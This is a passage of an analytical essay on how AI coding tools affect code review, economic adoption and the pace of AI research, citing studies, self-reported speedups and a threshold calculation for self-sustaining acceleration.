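There were 3.1 times as many changes, and the share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, so about 1.7 times as many changes received written comments. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about 11% more changes on average. People's capacity for careful review hardly changed, while the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

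Reading speed alone does not explain this. At ten words a line, a rough guess, someone could read an average developer's monthly changes in about two hours:

44 changes × 61 lines × 10 words / 238 words per minute = 113 minutes

This uses the size of a typical change, so a few very large ones could add a lot. Reviewers also have to work out how each change will affect the rest of the program, which takes far longer than reading it. He and colleagues found that changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, even allowing for their size, though they did not need more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code did need 11.8% more rounds.

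The company avoided the limit by letting people understand less of its software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up repairs. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but such measures miss faults that take longer to appear and programs that gradually become harder to maintain. Human review was less necessary than it seemed if quality holds up, but otherwise the company has postponed the work.

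AI can also help people review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers surveyed had used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty caused by the larger volume of changes. Developers with more changes to review may be more likely to use AI, so the survey can't show that the tools fail to help.

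Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects run by 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of changes showed traces of AI writing. When a change had no such traces, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Public projects may also differ from the private work companies do to build their leading models.

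### Slow adoption

Software that could replace skilled workers has no effect on growth until organisations use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and their forecasts could be wrong, but the reported and expected effects are tiny compared with the improvement in the models.

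The software company shows why adoption can take time even with plenty of money and enthusiasm. Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and rose further as the developer gained experience. Adoption raised output by 44% in the company's newer programs, while the estimated increase in programs begun before 2022 was 12% and could be due to chance. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which brought gains only after firms had reorganised work and trained people.

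Copying does not remove this delay, because each firm has its own procedures and old systems. But an AI laboratory can use its models in its own research before the rest of the economy adopts them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could improve faster while ordinary businesses noticed little change.

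### What AI adds to AI research so far

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the people and companies that use it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several.

| Measure | Reported increase | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' productivity, in a survey by the research organisation METR | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers themselves |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic | about 4 times | Anthropic |
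| Lines of code adopted per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times | Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic |

The figures point the same way, but they do not measure how much faster research progresses. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people can misjudge how fast they work. He and colleagues cite a trial with early 2025 tools in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Those tools are now old, and other experiments found that developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster.

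Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes it 1. The second is how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity. The third, about 6.5, measures how strongly the index responds to better software. The product has to exceed 1:

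1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1, so gain per point > 15%

Their estimate of the actual gain, 9%, rests on what engineers report and makes the product only 0.59.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One of the studies they list finds that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if research effort has grown at the same rate as before, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But the threshold is higher if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

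AI developers report that in tests on research tasks, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems, but rarely succeeded at complex debugging. Optimisation suits AI because a program can score each attempt immediately.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested less clearly defined work. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

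Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail, and authors may be hard to convince that another approach to their question is as good as their own. In both cases, though, engineering labour was plentiful and computing power was available, but the research still did not advance. The agents seem to have lacked the judgment to decide what to try and to interpret the results. That judgment is a form of expertise, and a company can't spread it by copying models that lack it.
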